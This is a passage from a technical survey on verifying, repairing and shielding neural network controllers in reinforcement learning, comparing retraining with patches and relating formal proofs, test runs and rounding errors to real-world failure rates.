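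The program must also list all the critical states. That is possible on a grid but not for the mountain car, whose position and velocity vary continuously. In principle, interval arithmetic can handle ranges of inputs and weights together, but the bounds become looser. In the two-parameter example, bounding the output for all x from 1.5 to 2 and the whole box of parameters at once gives an upper limit of 0.975 instead of 0.4. Proving B this way would require narrower ranges of x and a smaller box.

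The certificate holds only if the controller always takes its most probable action. If the controller samples actions at random, as PPO does while exploring, it will occasionally choose an unsafe one. The certificate also does not cover safety on the new task, where the holes are in different places.

In a train-and-verify cycle, keeping updates inside a certified box would prevent regressions in the properties the box covers, but it would not ensure progress on the property that failed. If every controller that satisfies the failed property lies outside the box, training inside it cannot satisfy that property. The engineer then has to try a new box around different parameters, or let training leave the box and verify the result again.

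### Verifying again after the parameters change

Once the parameters leave the certified box, the old proof no longer applies. For example, a proof of property B that splits the ReLU units into on and off cases can rule out the case where ReLU(x − 1) is off, because x − 1 is at least 0.5 throughout the interval. If retraining changes the unit to ReLU(x − 1.6), the unit is off at x = 1.5, so the case that was ruled out can occur.

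Software engineers face a similar problem when they edit a verified program, and they have good tools for rechecking only what changed. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tools do not transfer easily to neural networks because a program edit usually affects a small part of the code, while an update to a network changes weights in many layers.

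Verifiers can still save time by reusing earlier work, but most recent results concern repeated checks of one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier records combinations of on and off units that it has found to be impossible. If a later check of the same network covers a subset of the earlier inputs, those combinations remain impossible, and the verifier can skip them.

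They tested this on checks from the real train-and-verify cycle that trained certificates for the docking spacecraft. The verifier had to split the set of inputs in 491 of the cycle's 680 checks, and reusing the impossible combinations cut the average time for these from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The verifier reused them only between the pieces of a single check, not from one round of retraining to the next, because the proof that reuse is sound assumes that the network stays the same.

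Das and colleagues studied another kind of reuse called proof sharing. The verifier stores a range of values at a middle layer and proves that every value in it leads to an acceptable output. If a later check produces only values inside this range, the verifier can stop at that layer. Whether this saves time depends on the network. Verification ran 1.91 times as fast on one digit classifier trained for verifiability, where 87 per cent of checks fell inside a stored range. It slowed by about a tenth on an image classifier with ordinary training, because no checks fell inside a stored range and the comparisons were wasted.

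Where sharing did not help, it slowed verification by 1 to 14 per cent. Das and colleagues built a tool that tests a small sample of checks in advance and turns sharing off when it is unlikely to help, which reduced the average slowdown in such cases to 1.6 per cent. They also found that networks trained for certified robustness generally allowed more sharing. Training against a verifier's bounds may therefore speed up repeated checks by allowing more sharing, as well as by making each proof easier.

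In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether work from verifying one network can speed up verifying another. They expressed each check as an optimisation problem and started the solver from the search it had completed for an earlier check. When only the size of the permitted input change differed, and the network was robust in both cases, this cut the average time by 89 to 97 per cent. When the network differed, the average time fell from 978 to 350 seconds, but of 133 such checks, 54 became faster and 43 slower.

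Those networks were separate digit classifiers of different sizes, so the experiment does not show what would happen with one network before and after retraining. The two versions would usually be more alike, which might help. The solver was also general-purpose and lacked the specialised techniques of leading verifiers, so there was more time to save.

Reusing the solver's earlier work after retraining can also make verification unsound. The earlier search produces shortcuts that exclude parts of the problem, and a shortcut that was valid for the old weights could exclude a real violation under the new ones. Bosman and colleagues note that old bounds and shortcuts need rechecking when the weights change, because they may no longer hold. Keeping only the order in which the solver split the cases is safer, because a poor order slows the search but cannot hide a violation.

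Elsaleh and colleagues mention several earlier tools for changed networks, including IVAN, which reuses successful case splits, and FANC, which transfers bounds to approximate versions of a network. These tools are closer to what a train-and-verify cycle needs. But retraining after a failed check is meant to change the network's behaviour, which an approximate copy is meant to preserve.

Retraining only some of the layers would let the verifier reuse more of the old proof. If the later layers stay fixed, any range of middle-layer values it has already proved acceptable remains so, and only the earlier layers need new bounds. If the early layers stay fixed, their bounds remain valid and the verifier can start from the first layer that changed. As with a certified box, the permitted changes may not be enough to correct the fault.

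## Patching a controller instead of retraining it

An engineer can leave a controller's parameters unchanged and add a correction that applies only where the controller fails. Kresse and colleagues propose such patches because retraining changes the controller globally and may cause new failures.

The two-parameter controller u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1) shows the difference. With w = 0.9 and v = 2, it violates property A, which requires an output of at least 0.5 for x from 0.5 to 1. Raising w to 1 repaired A but broke property B, which concerns x from 1.5 to 2. A patch could instead add

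p(x) = 0.05 − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1.1)

This equals 0.05 up to x = 1, falls to zero at x = 1.1 and stays there. The output at x = 0.5 rises from 0.45 to 0.5, so A holds. B still holds because the outputs it covers are unchanged. The drawback is a slightly larger network.

### Side effects in networks without a control loop

Researchers first developed repairs with guarantees for networks that make single decisions. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues hold the faulty inputs constant and use a verifier to find the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects the outputs.

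Even the smallest change in weights that achieves a repair can greatly alter a network's other behaviour. One study tested a method for finding such changes on a digit classifier with 100 watermarks, which are secret images that the owner had trained it to label in a chosen way as proof of ownership. Changing the label of a single watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97 per cent to an average of 87 per cent when the method minimised the largest weight change, and 94 per cent when it minimised the sum of the changes. With five watermarks, accuracy fell to 59 and 86 per cent respectively. Wurm defines repair as changing at most k parameters, so that the rest of the safety case remains valid, but these results suggest that keeping k small does not guarantee this.

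Goldberger and colleagues also tried a full repair loop on one of the ACAS Xu networks. They stopped it after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modification.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) made the calculation much faster. Its method uses the original network to determine which units are on and changes only a second copy, which computes the values, so a repair no longer moves any switching points. The output then depends linearly on changes to any one layer, so a standard optimiser can find the smallest repair or prove that no change to that layer will work.

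"Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks" compares the side effects of provable repair with those of fine-tuning, which trains the network further on a small set of mostly new examples. One test used 5,466 points that an ACAS Xu network had originally classified correctly. After provable repair, the network still classified all of them correctly, but after fine-tuning it misclassified 650, or 12 per cent. Fine-tuning also failed to repair the network, and errors on its own training points rose from 3 to 181. This is direct evidence that further training can introduce new failures, but it comes from one network and one choice of settings. In a test on digits obscured by fog, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 percentage points with one learning rate and 3.2 with another. Provable repair lowered it by 2.4 or 5.9 points, depending on which layer was repaired.

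The ACAS Xu guarantee covers only ten two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional input space, because the method has to find every region where the network is linear, which was too slow in higher dimensions. The repaired network still violated the property at 290 of 5,466 other points where the original network had violated it.

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) build patches that work like p(x). For each linear region that contains a fault, they add a small network that is active there and drops to zero just outside. They repaired 87 faulty regions in a simplified collision-avoidance network without breaking a mirror-image property in any of the 79 regions where it held. The patches added about 5,700 parameters to the original network's 3,000.

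Their digit experiment also separates two kinds of retraining. The original network's test accuracy was 98.0 per cent.

| Faulty images corrected | Local patches | Retraining with the original data | Fine-tuning without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% |

The faulty images came from the test set of 10,000, so correcting 100 of them by itself raises accuracy by one percentage point. Retraining with the original data therefore caused no net loss on the other images, while fine-tuning without it caused large losses. A train-and-verify cycle is more like the retraining, because it usually continues to train on the original task. But average accuracy can stay the same or improve even when the network gets worse on some inputs.

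In later work on single decisions, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to repair networks that discriminate between individuals. The repairs carried over to at most 93 per cent of the input space.

### Why the repair must come before the violation

All these methods need to know which outputs are wrong. In a closed loop, the wrong action may come well before the violation.

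Suppose a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 40 metres per second. In the adaptive cruise control (ACC) benchmark that Kresse and colleagues use, each action lasts 0.1 seconds and the brakes can reduce the closing speed by up to 100 metres per second squared, far more than a real car's. The distance needed to avoid a collision is

v² / (2 · 100) = 40² / 200 = 8 metres

If the controller coasts at a gap of 10 metres, the gap shrinks to 6 metres, then to 2, and the cars collide during the third step. Full braking at 2 metres cannot prevent a collision in the next step, and at 6 metres it only delays the collision to the end of the second step. The action to repair is therefore the one at 10 metres, where the car can still stop in time. A rule that only blocks actions with an unsafe next state would allow coasting at 10 metres and again at 6, leaving no safe action at 2.

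### How ReachECO finds and installs a patch

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, works with controllers that use one action for each box-shaped cell of the state space, as Trainify's do. Their controllers compare each state variable with a set of thresholds and pass the yes-or-no answers through small lookup tables. Gradient-based training still works on this design, and the trained controller is an exact digital circuit. The repair goes as follows:

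1. Start from boxes that cover all permitted starting states, and compute which boxes the system can reach at each step.
2. Collect every reached box where the controller's action could lead to an unsafe state or to a state known to be beyond rescue. If there are none, go on to the next step. Stop when the step limit is reached or when all the new boxes lie inside the previous ones, which proves safety for all time.
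3. For each collected box, search for actions that keep the system safe for a required number of steps, at first one. Every box that an action might lead to needs a safe action of its own.
4. If the search fails, go back to the box one step earlier and require one more safe step. If there is no earlier step, give up.
5. Record the safe actions from each successful search as a constraint, and choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold.
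6. Patch the cells whose action has changed, and resume line 1 from the earliest step that the change affects.

In the car example, ReachECO collects the state at 2 metres and finds no safe action. It goes back to 6 metres, where it must find two safe steps and fails again, then to 10 metres, where it must find three and succeeds. But it might not choose full braking there, because slowing by only 40 metres per second squared at 10 metres and then braking fully also avoids a collision for three steps. The cars would then collide in the fourth step, and the forward computation would later find that collision and start another search.

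ReachECO avoids repeating such searches by recording regions from which every action it may try leads to states already beyond rescue. On ACC with starting distances of up to 30 metres, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. Supplying the exact set of states beyond rescue in advance cut it to 3 seconds.

Constraints can conflict because each cell has only one action. For example, the car might have to steer in opposite directions from two boxes in the same cell to avoid an obstacle. When this happens, ReachECO moves the conflicting constraints from the current round back one step, so that the car can approach on a different course. Constraints that have reached the starting states are permanent. New permanent constraints may override earlier ones that have not reached the starting states, but if permanent constraints conflict with each other, ReachECO fails.

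The finished patch uses the controller's own thresholds to identify a repaired cell, then adds a stored correction to the output. The correction is zero in every other cell.

Although the controller's outputs change only in the patched cells, the system's behaviour can change elsewhere. A car that brakes earlier passes through states it would not otherwise have visited, and the controller's original action there may be unsafe. Line 6 checks for this in runs from the permitted starting states. It does not check runs from other states, so a patch could make some of them fail. Only runs that never enter a patched cell are certain to stay the same.

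### What the proofs guarantee

If ReachECO returns a controller, the soundness theorem guarantees that no run from the permitted starting states becomes unsafe within the step limit. If line 2 proved safety for all time, the guarantee has no step limit. The theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the real system can reach. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends once the system enters the goal region safely.

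ReachECO terminates with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown" if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver in line 5 finds a valid choice whenever one exists. Each new constraint rules out the controller that has just failed, and the permanent constraints only accumulate. With *n* cells and *a* alternative actions, there are at most (*a* + 1)ⁿ controllers to rule out. The Car2D benchmark below has 40,000 cells and eight alternatives, which makes the bound 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the proof gives no useful time limit. Still, retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

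The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO finds a certified controller if there is one with the same cells and actions that the verifier can prove safe using its approximate boxes. The guarantee requires an exhaustive search, which Kresse and colleagues call largely aspirational. A weaker version requires only that the search try the actions of one such controller. In practice, an "unknown" result can mean that no safe controller exists, the verifier was too coarse, the search did not try the right actions, or the solver ran out of time.

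### Results on three benchmarks

Kresse and colleagues tested nine controllers. In ACC, a car must not hit the car in front, and in Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. Docking2D uses the same spacecraft model as the certificate study by Mandal and colleagues. The ACC figures below are averages over runs in which ReachECO was given the hopeless states in advance.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Reward before and after | Time |
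|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 2 | 5 of 5 | 91 | 2,434 → 3,861 | 2 seconds |
| Docking2D, first controller | 4 | yes | 5 | 3.07 → 3.07 | 15 minutes |
| Docking2D, second controller | 4 | yes | 0 | 2.99 → 2.99 | 23 minutes |
| Docking2D, third controller | 4 | yes | 3,309 | 3.00 → 3.06 | 65 minutes |
| Car2D | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | not reported | 42 seconds |

No controller's average reward fell in the cases where it was measured. The gain on ACC was large because a collision carries a 2,000-point penalty. Between 12 and 33 per cent of simulated runs had a collision before the repair, and none did afterwards.

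The second docking controller needed no patch, so it counts as a success only for verification. The third was safe from only 76 per cent of sampled starting points before its repair. Its patch changed a tiny fraction of about 690 million cells but used about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the 6,900 in the controller itself.

On Car2D, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs. The simulated cars almost never entered some of the regions that ReachECO patched. The patch may have removed a rare fault there, or it may only have made the proof easier for a coarse verifier.

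The searches also depended on task-specific knowledge. For ACC starts up to 100 metres away, ReachECO's general search over 11 actions had to look at least 11 steps ahead, which was infeasible unless the hopeless states were already known. Kresse and colleagues instead made full braking the only alternative action, and the search then took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells. For docking, the search tried the action of a backup controller that heads for the target at a fixed speed. Such shortcuts are harder to find for systems with many state variables.

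### Patching and retraining on the same task

Kresse and colleagues compared patching with retraining only on ACC. Two of their methods repeatedly fine-tuned a controller on failures the verifier found, with full braking as the correct action, and on 100,000 safe transitions from the original controller. A third trained the controller for 200,000 more steps of DRL using STLGym, a tool that turns a safety requirement into a reward. They also tried Fu and Li's patches. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the last column gives the average size of the change in the action.

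| Method | Controller | Certified | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | lookup tables | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning | lookup tables | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning | ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Fu and Li's patches | ReLU network | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, hopeless states unknown | lookup tables | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
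| STLGym, hopeless states unknown | ReLU network | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

On the same type of controller, fine-tuning changed the actions nine times as much on average as ReachECO did, which supports the claim that retraining has more widespread effects. The share of changed states exaggerates how widespread they are, because a difference of one part in a million counts as a change. On the ReLU network, the average change from fine-tuning was no larger than ReachECO's, although that network had fewer faults to begin with.

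The experiment counts changed actions. This does not show whether retraining introduces new failures, because a changed action may be as safe as the old one or safer. Both fine-tuning loops ended with a proof, so any new failures from the permitted starting states had disappeared by then. Kresse and colleagues did not report how many appeared during fine-tuning, although the verifier's results from each round could have shown this.

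The STLGym training runs never produced a controller that was safe in every simulation, and in some of these training runs the task reward fell sharply. That drop is hard to attribute to retraining itself, because the new reward depended only on the distance between the cars and no longer on gentle driving.

Other studies suggest that changing a controller's parameters doesn't have to hurt its performance much. The fine-tuning loop for lookup tables adapts a method from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), which repaired three unsafe DRL agents five times each. The agents' performance usually rose slightly, and any losses were trivial.

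Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, change a controller's parameters while protecting what a verifier has already proved. They divide the starting states into regions and verify each one. Their program then tries random parameter changes to repair the failed regions, with a penalty that protects the verified ones, and the verifier checks the result. The previously verified regions consistently passed again, but the method repaired 81.4 per cent of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle and only 23.5 per cent for the mountain car.

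*Safe-by-Repair* (2021) also preserves a controller's proven safe states while correcting a counterexample. Like ReachECO, it requires a special type of controller, in this case a two-level lattice network.

### Overriding the controller only where verification failed

A shield is a program that checks each action while the controller is in use and replaces any that would violate the requirement. It works with an ordinary network and doesn't change its parameters, but checking every action takes time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to find where the shield can safely stay off.

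In one study, researchers trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 test runs, but the verifier found inputs on which each of them would act unsafely. An always-on shield replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions but made runs take 31 to 40 times as long.

To reduce this overhead, Corsi and colleagues first divide the input space into small regions and use samples to estimate which regions are safe. A verifier then checks the apparently safe regions and reclassifies any where it finds a violation as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions per controller in Particle World, too many to search quickly, so the program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The shield switches on only when the system enters one of these merged regions. They can include some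 safe states, where running the shield takes unnecessary time but does not weaken the guarantee.

| Task | Share of time the shield was on | Slowdown, shield always on | Slowdown, shield guided by verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

For Mapless Navigation, they skipped the formal verification to save time, so those controllers have only a statistical guarantee.

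Guided shielding uses a partial proof, which a train-and-verify cycle discards when it retrains. If the verifier proves that the controller meets the requirement in 12 of 13 regions, the controller can act alone in those 12 while the shield covers the last. However, the shield must remain available as long as the controller is in use, and someone has to supply a model of the system and express the requirement in logic. The action the shield substitutes is safe but not necessarily good. A shield that looks only one step ahead would intervene too late for the car at 6 metres.

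Kresse and colleagues describe their patch as closely related to a precomputed shield, since using it takes only a table lookup. If engineers later retrain the controller, they have to verify the patched version again or recompute the regions where the shield can stay off, which took about two hours per controller in Particle World.

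## What a verified property says about reliability in use

Retraining, patching and shielding can all end with a proof, but people who rely on a controller also want to know how often it will fail. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. For example, a small racing car that has a 91 per cent chance of getting round each corner, independently of the others, has about a 39 per cent chance of getting round ten in a row. A proof shows that a model of the system has a certain property from every state in a certain set, but it doesn't give a probability of this kind.

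### From a proof to a failure rate

A proof rules out failure in a particular run if four conditions hold:

- The property covers every failure that matters, for as long as the run lasts.
- The real system behaves as the model allows.
- The run starts from a state in the verified set.
- The deployed computer produces the same outputs as the verified network.

A run can fail only if at least one condition breaks, which gives an upper limit:

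P(failure) ≤ P(failure of a kind not covered) + P(model wrong) + P(start outside the set) + P(outputs differ)

The true failure rate can be far below this limit, because a run that breaks a condition may still succeed. Sinha and colleagues gave the verified mountain car a small initial velocity that its proof did not cover. This made the third term close to 1, but only 1.6 runs in 100,000 fell short, a rate that could not have been calculated from the proof.

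### Properties that miss the failure

Most work on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, verifies one output at a time. A typical property requires the network to advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft stay apart, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

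Their method starts from near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet, and works backwards to see whether any of them could have begun with the aircraft out of range. It rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, which keeps the number of cases finite. The search usually found such a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying it without the rounding confirmed that it was real. In one case, an aircraft was already leaving the path of another behind it when the network turned it back into that path.

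Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks to satisfy a property of single outputs. Their repair cycle achieved this, but satisfying that property does not rule out collisions like these.

Sometimes engineers know which property they want but have no tool that can check it. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to prove that a centimetre-sized glider modelled on a winged seed would, from any starting state, eventually get close to a target line and stay close. One of their tools could not handle the equations of motion, and the other could follow the flight only for a limited time. They replaced the property with two simpler ones, which together do not imply the original. Landers and Doryab describe a more basic limit, which is that engineers can verify only selected desirable properties because they use neural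 networks for functions that nobody can write down in full.

A controller can also score high on a verified property and still fail often. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to avoid obstacles, then computed every action a controller might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. Their "safety rate" is the share of states in which all these actions stay within safety margins.

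In simulation, a controller trained with the standard algorithm TD3 had a safety rate of 98.4 per cent but collided in 15 per cent of runs. One trained with RCPO, which limits the average penalty for risky behaviour, had a lower safety rate, 97.4 per cent, but collided in only 4 per cent of runs. A run passes through many states, and one bad action can end it. Even in the TD3 runs that ended in a collision, 85.2 per cent of states passed the check.

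The method that He and colleagues developed did best on both measures, with a safety rate of 99.1 per cent and collisions in 1.7 per cent of runs. On a physical robot, its success rate fell from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent, while its safety rate stayed at about 99 per cent.

### A racing car in two hallways

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compared verification results with crashes on a real car. The controllers received 21 laser distance readings and steered a small car at constant throttle through a hallway with right-angled corners. The property required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one corner.

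Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 such controllers with the algorithms TD3 and DDPG, and the tool Verisig verified seven. It ran out of time on four and crashed on one, so it did not show that any of these five was unsafe. The researchers then drove each controller in a real hallway of the same size, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unaltered. The model left out reflections, which can make the laser miss a wall.

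| Controllers | Number | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDPG, verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All verified | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

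With the surfaces covered, the model was nearly right, and the verified controllers avoided a crash in 91 per cent of runs. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. But the controllers without a proof avoided a crash in 90 per cent of runs, so the experiment does not show that verified controllers were safer. The remaining crashes came from laser faults that remained despite the covering.

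With the surfaces uncovered, crashes depended much more on the training algorithm than on whether a controller had been verified. The two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs, more often than the four unverified ones, although six controllers are too few to establish a pattern.

The difficulty of the proof may have been more informative than its result. Verisig had to divide the range of starting positions into 0.2-centimetre pieces for the two verified DDPG controllers, while 0.5-centimetre pieces were small enough for the TD3 ones. Ivanov and colleagues explain that needing smaller pieces can mean a controller is more sensitive to changes in its input. A study that reports only which controllers passed leaves out this possible sign of sensitivity.

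They also tried to train controllers to handle the failure. They reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five laser readings near the corner, and four of the controllers stayed safe in between 24 and 83 per cent of runs. Although they knew what the model lacked, none of the training algorithms they used could produce a controller that coped with the missing readings.

### Other errors in the model

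A proof can allow for an inaccurate model by bounding the model's error and showing that the property holds for every error within the bound. But the bound can rest on a false assumption. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) re-examined a controller for a small wheeled robot. Its design relied on an error bound that assumed the same action always has the same effect. In a simulator with random variation, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state ended in a collision.

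Sangeerth and colleagues replaced this bound with a bound on the average error that holds with a stated probability. The average can be small even when the error at individual steps is large, so this bound alone does not limit how far a single run may stray.

Verification can also reveal errors in the model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved conditions under which a car in a single motorway lane never collides, however long the trip. In the process, they found that the written specification did not match the simulator supplied for training. Trying to reconcile the two produced many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

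### Wider starting regions and hardware tests

Proofs often cover a narrow range of starting states. The racing car started within a band 20 centimetres wide. Mandal and colleagues reduced the docking spacecraft's starting distance to simplify the problem and left larger distances to later work.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) repeat training and verification to widen the range of starting states from which a controller passes verification. They train a controller for a small region of starting states, test it on random starts from that region, and train it again on any failures. When the controller passes, they enlarge the region and repeat the process. If they cannot find a controller that passes on the larger region, they return to the last controller that passed and enlarge its region in another direction. The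 final regions were 6 times as large as the initial one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a four-rotor drone.

They also compared controllers from the first and last stages, all of which had passed the test for their own region. On the cart, a first-stage controller trained without noise failed to balance the pole. One trained with random noise in its readings and actions succeeded, but was less steady than its final version. In a more detailed simulator of the drone, both final controllers completed the course, but neither first-stage one did. These results are unusually direct evidence that later rounds can improve a controller outside the simulator used for training.

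The verifier may not have caused the improvement, because the final controllers had also trained for longer. Curcio and colleagues trained other controllers by ordinary deep reinforcement learning (DRL) for comparison, but did not give the two methods equal computing time. For the cart, their own method took about 2.5 hours on 1,000 processor cores, while DRL took about 4 hours on one high-end processor. The DRL controllers failed the test and never ran on the hardware, so their reliability there is unknown.

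Both final controllers for the cart passed verification, but in hardware tests in still air, the one trained with noise settled in 1 to 2 seconds and the other took 14 to 19. A linear controller for the drone had a mathematical certificate, but it failed when a powerful fan blew across the course.

### Rounding in the deployed computer

A verifier usually treats a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1.

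Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that a change in a sum's result would switch the network to wrong answers. On one graphics processor, a version of the network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed some of these switches, including a switch that depended only on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

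These networks were sabotaged classifiers, so the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates the proof of an ordinary controller. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when a property holds by a very small margin. The certificate for the docking spacecraft, for example, had to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, which leaves little room for rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can also exploit rounding by constructing special input images.

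Szász and colleagues prove that even simple interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the deployed network's outputs if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the deployed computer. That requires a computer that always performs the operations in the same order. Another solution is to avoid rounding, either with whole-number arithmetic or with controllers built as digital circuits, like those Kresse and colleagues repaired.

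### What clean test runs can support

Testing on the real system avoids many of these mismatches but is weak evidence about rare failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

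p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Ten clean runs of the racing car would leave open a crash rate of up to 26 per cent by the exact formula. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million clean runs, or about 243 days of non-stop driving at 7 seconds per run.

A proof is most valuable when failures are too rare for simulation to find reliably. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft were also closing in height. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so most contained none. A batch with no collisions would correctly support a collision rate below 2 in a million, but the system's fault would go undetected. In all the simulated collisions of this kind, the aircraft with the system was flying at 343 feet per second or less,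 while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran restricted that aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that no collision could occur under their assumptions. Simulations could not have established this, however many ran without a collision. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs to the grid, so the deployed system would have to round them too.

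Sampled tests have a further weakness in a train-and-verify cycle. Retraining changes the controller, so clean runs of the old version no longer count towards n. Curcio and colleagues accordingly restart their test from zero after each change. But repeated testing also gives bad controllers more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a test passes an unacceptable controller 1 per cent of the time, and the cycle tests 50 such controllers. The chance that at least one passes is

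1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Reusing the same test runs to choose a controller can make it look more reliable than it is. A final batch of new runs, used only once, gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen controller. A sound verifier's proofs remain valid however often the training cycle calls it.

### Requirements left out of the cycle

Even with a sound verifier, a list of passed properties can make a controller look more reliable than it is if the same properties guided its training. With w = 1, the two-parameter controller u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1) satisfies properties A and B at both v = 2.2 and v = 3.2. Suppose the engineer also needs the output to stay above −0.5 but left this requirement out of the training and verification cycle. At x = 2, the outputs are −0.2 and −1.2, so only the controller with v = 2.2 is acceptable. Both controllers still pass every property in the cycle, because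 the proofs of A and B, though valid, don't cover the missing requirement.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as a system improving on a specified measure at the expense of its main task or other requirements. It reviews 74 papers from several fields of AI that measured some additional requirement, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve that measure, and in 48 they studied the effect on other measures. These counts measure how often researchers looked for the problem, not how often it occurs.

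To check whether a train-and-verify cycle has removed faults or only moved them, engineers can write down all their requirements before training and withhold some from the cycle. At the end, they verify the withheld properties on the first controller, the last one, and one from ordinary training. If the last controller does better on the properties used for feedback but worse on the withheld ones, the cycle has only moved the faults. The withheld properties should cover different kinds of failure, since a controller that satisfies a feedback property would probably also satisfy a near-copy of it.

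An independent simulation may then reveal failures that the verified properties don't cover. It should use a different simulator, with starting states and disturbances from records of actual use, if they exist. Simulating the verified properties again, as Jin and colleagues did with Trainify, helps check the proof but doesn't test whether the right properties were chosen.

Some studies include parts of such a check. Curcio et al. moved their final drone controllers to a second simulator, supplied by the drone's manufacturer, before flying them. Fu and Li checked that their patches had not broken a second property of a collision-avoidance network. He et al. verified a safety measure not used in training, and it ranked the controllers differently from the cost used in training. RCPO had the lowest average cost, but the method He et al. proposed had the highest safety rate.

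If a controller fails a property withheld from training and engineers retrain it to satisfy that property, the property is no longer an independent check. They need a new withheld property for the next check.
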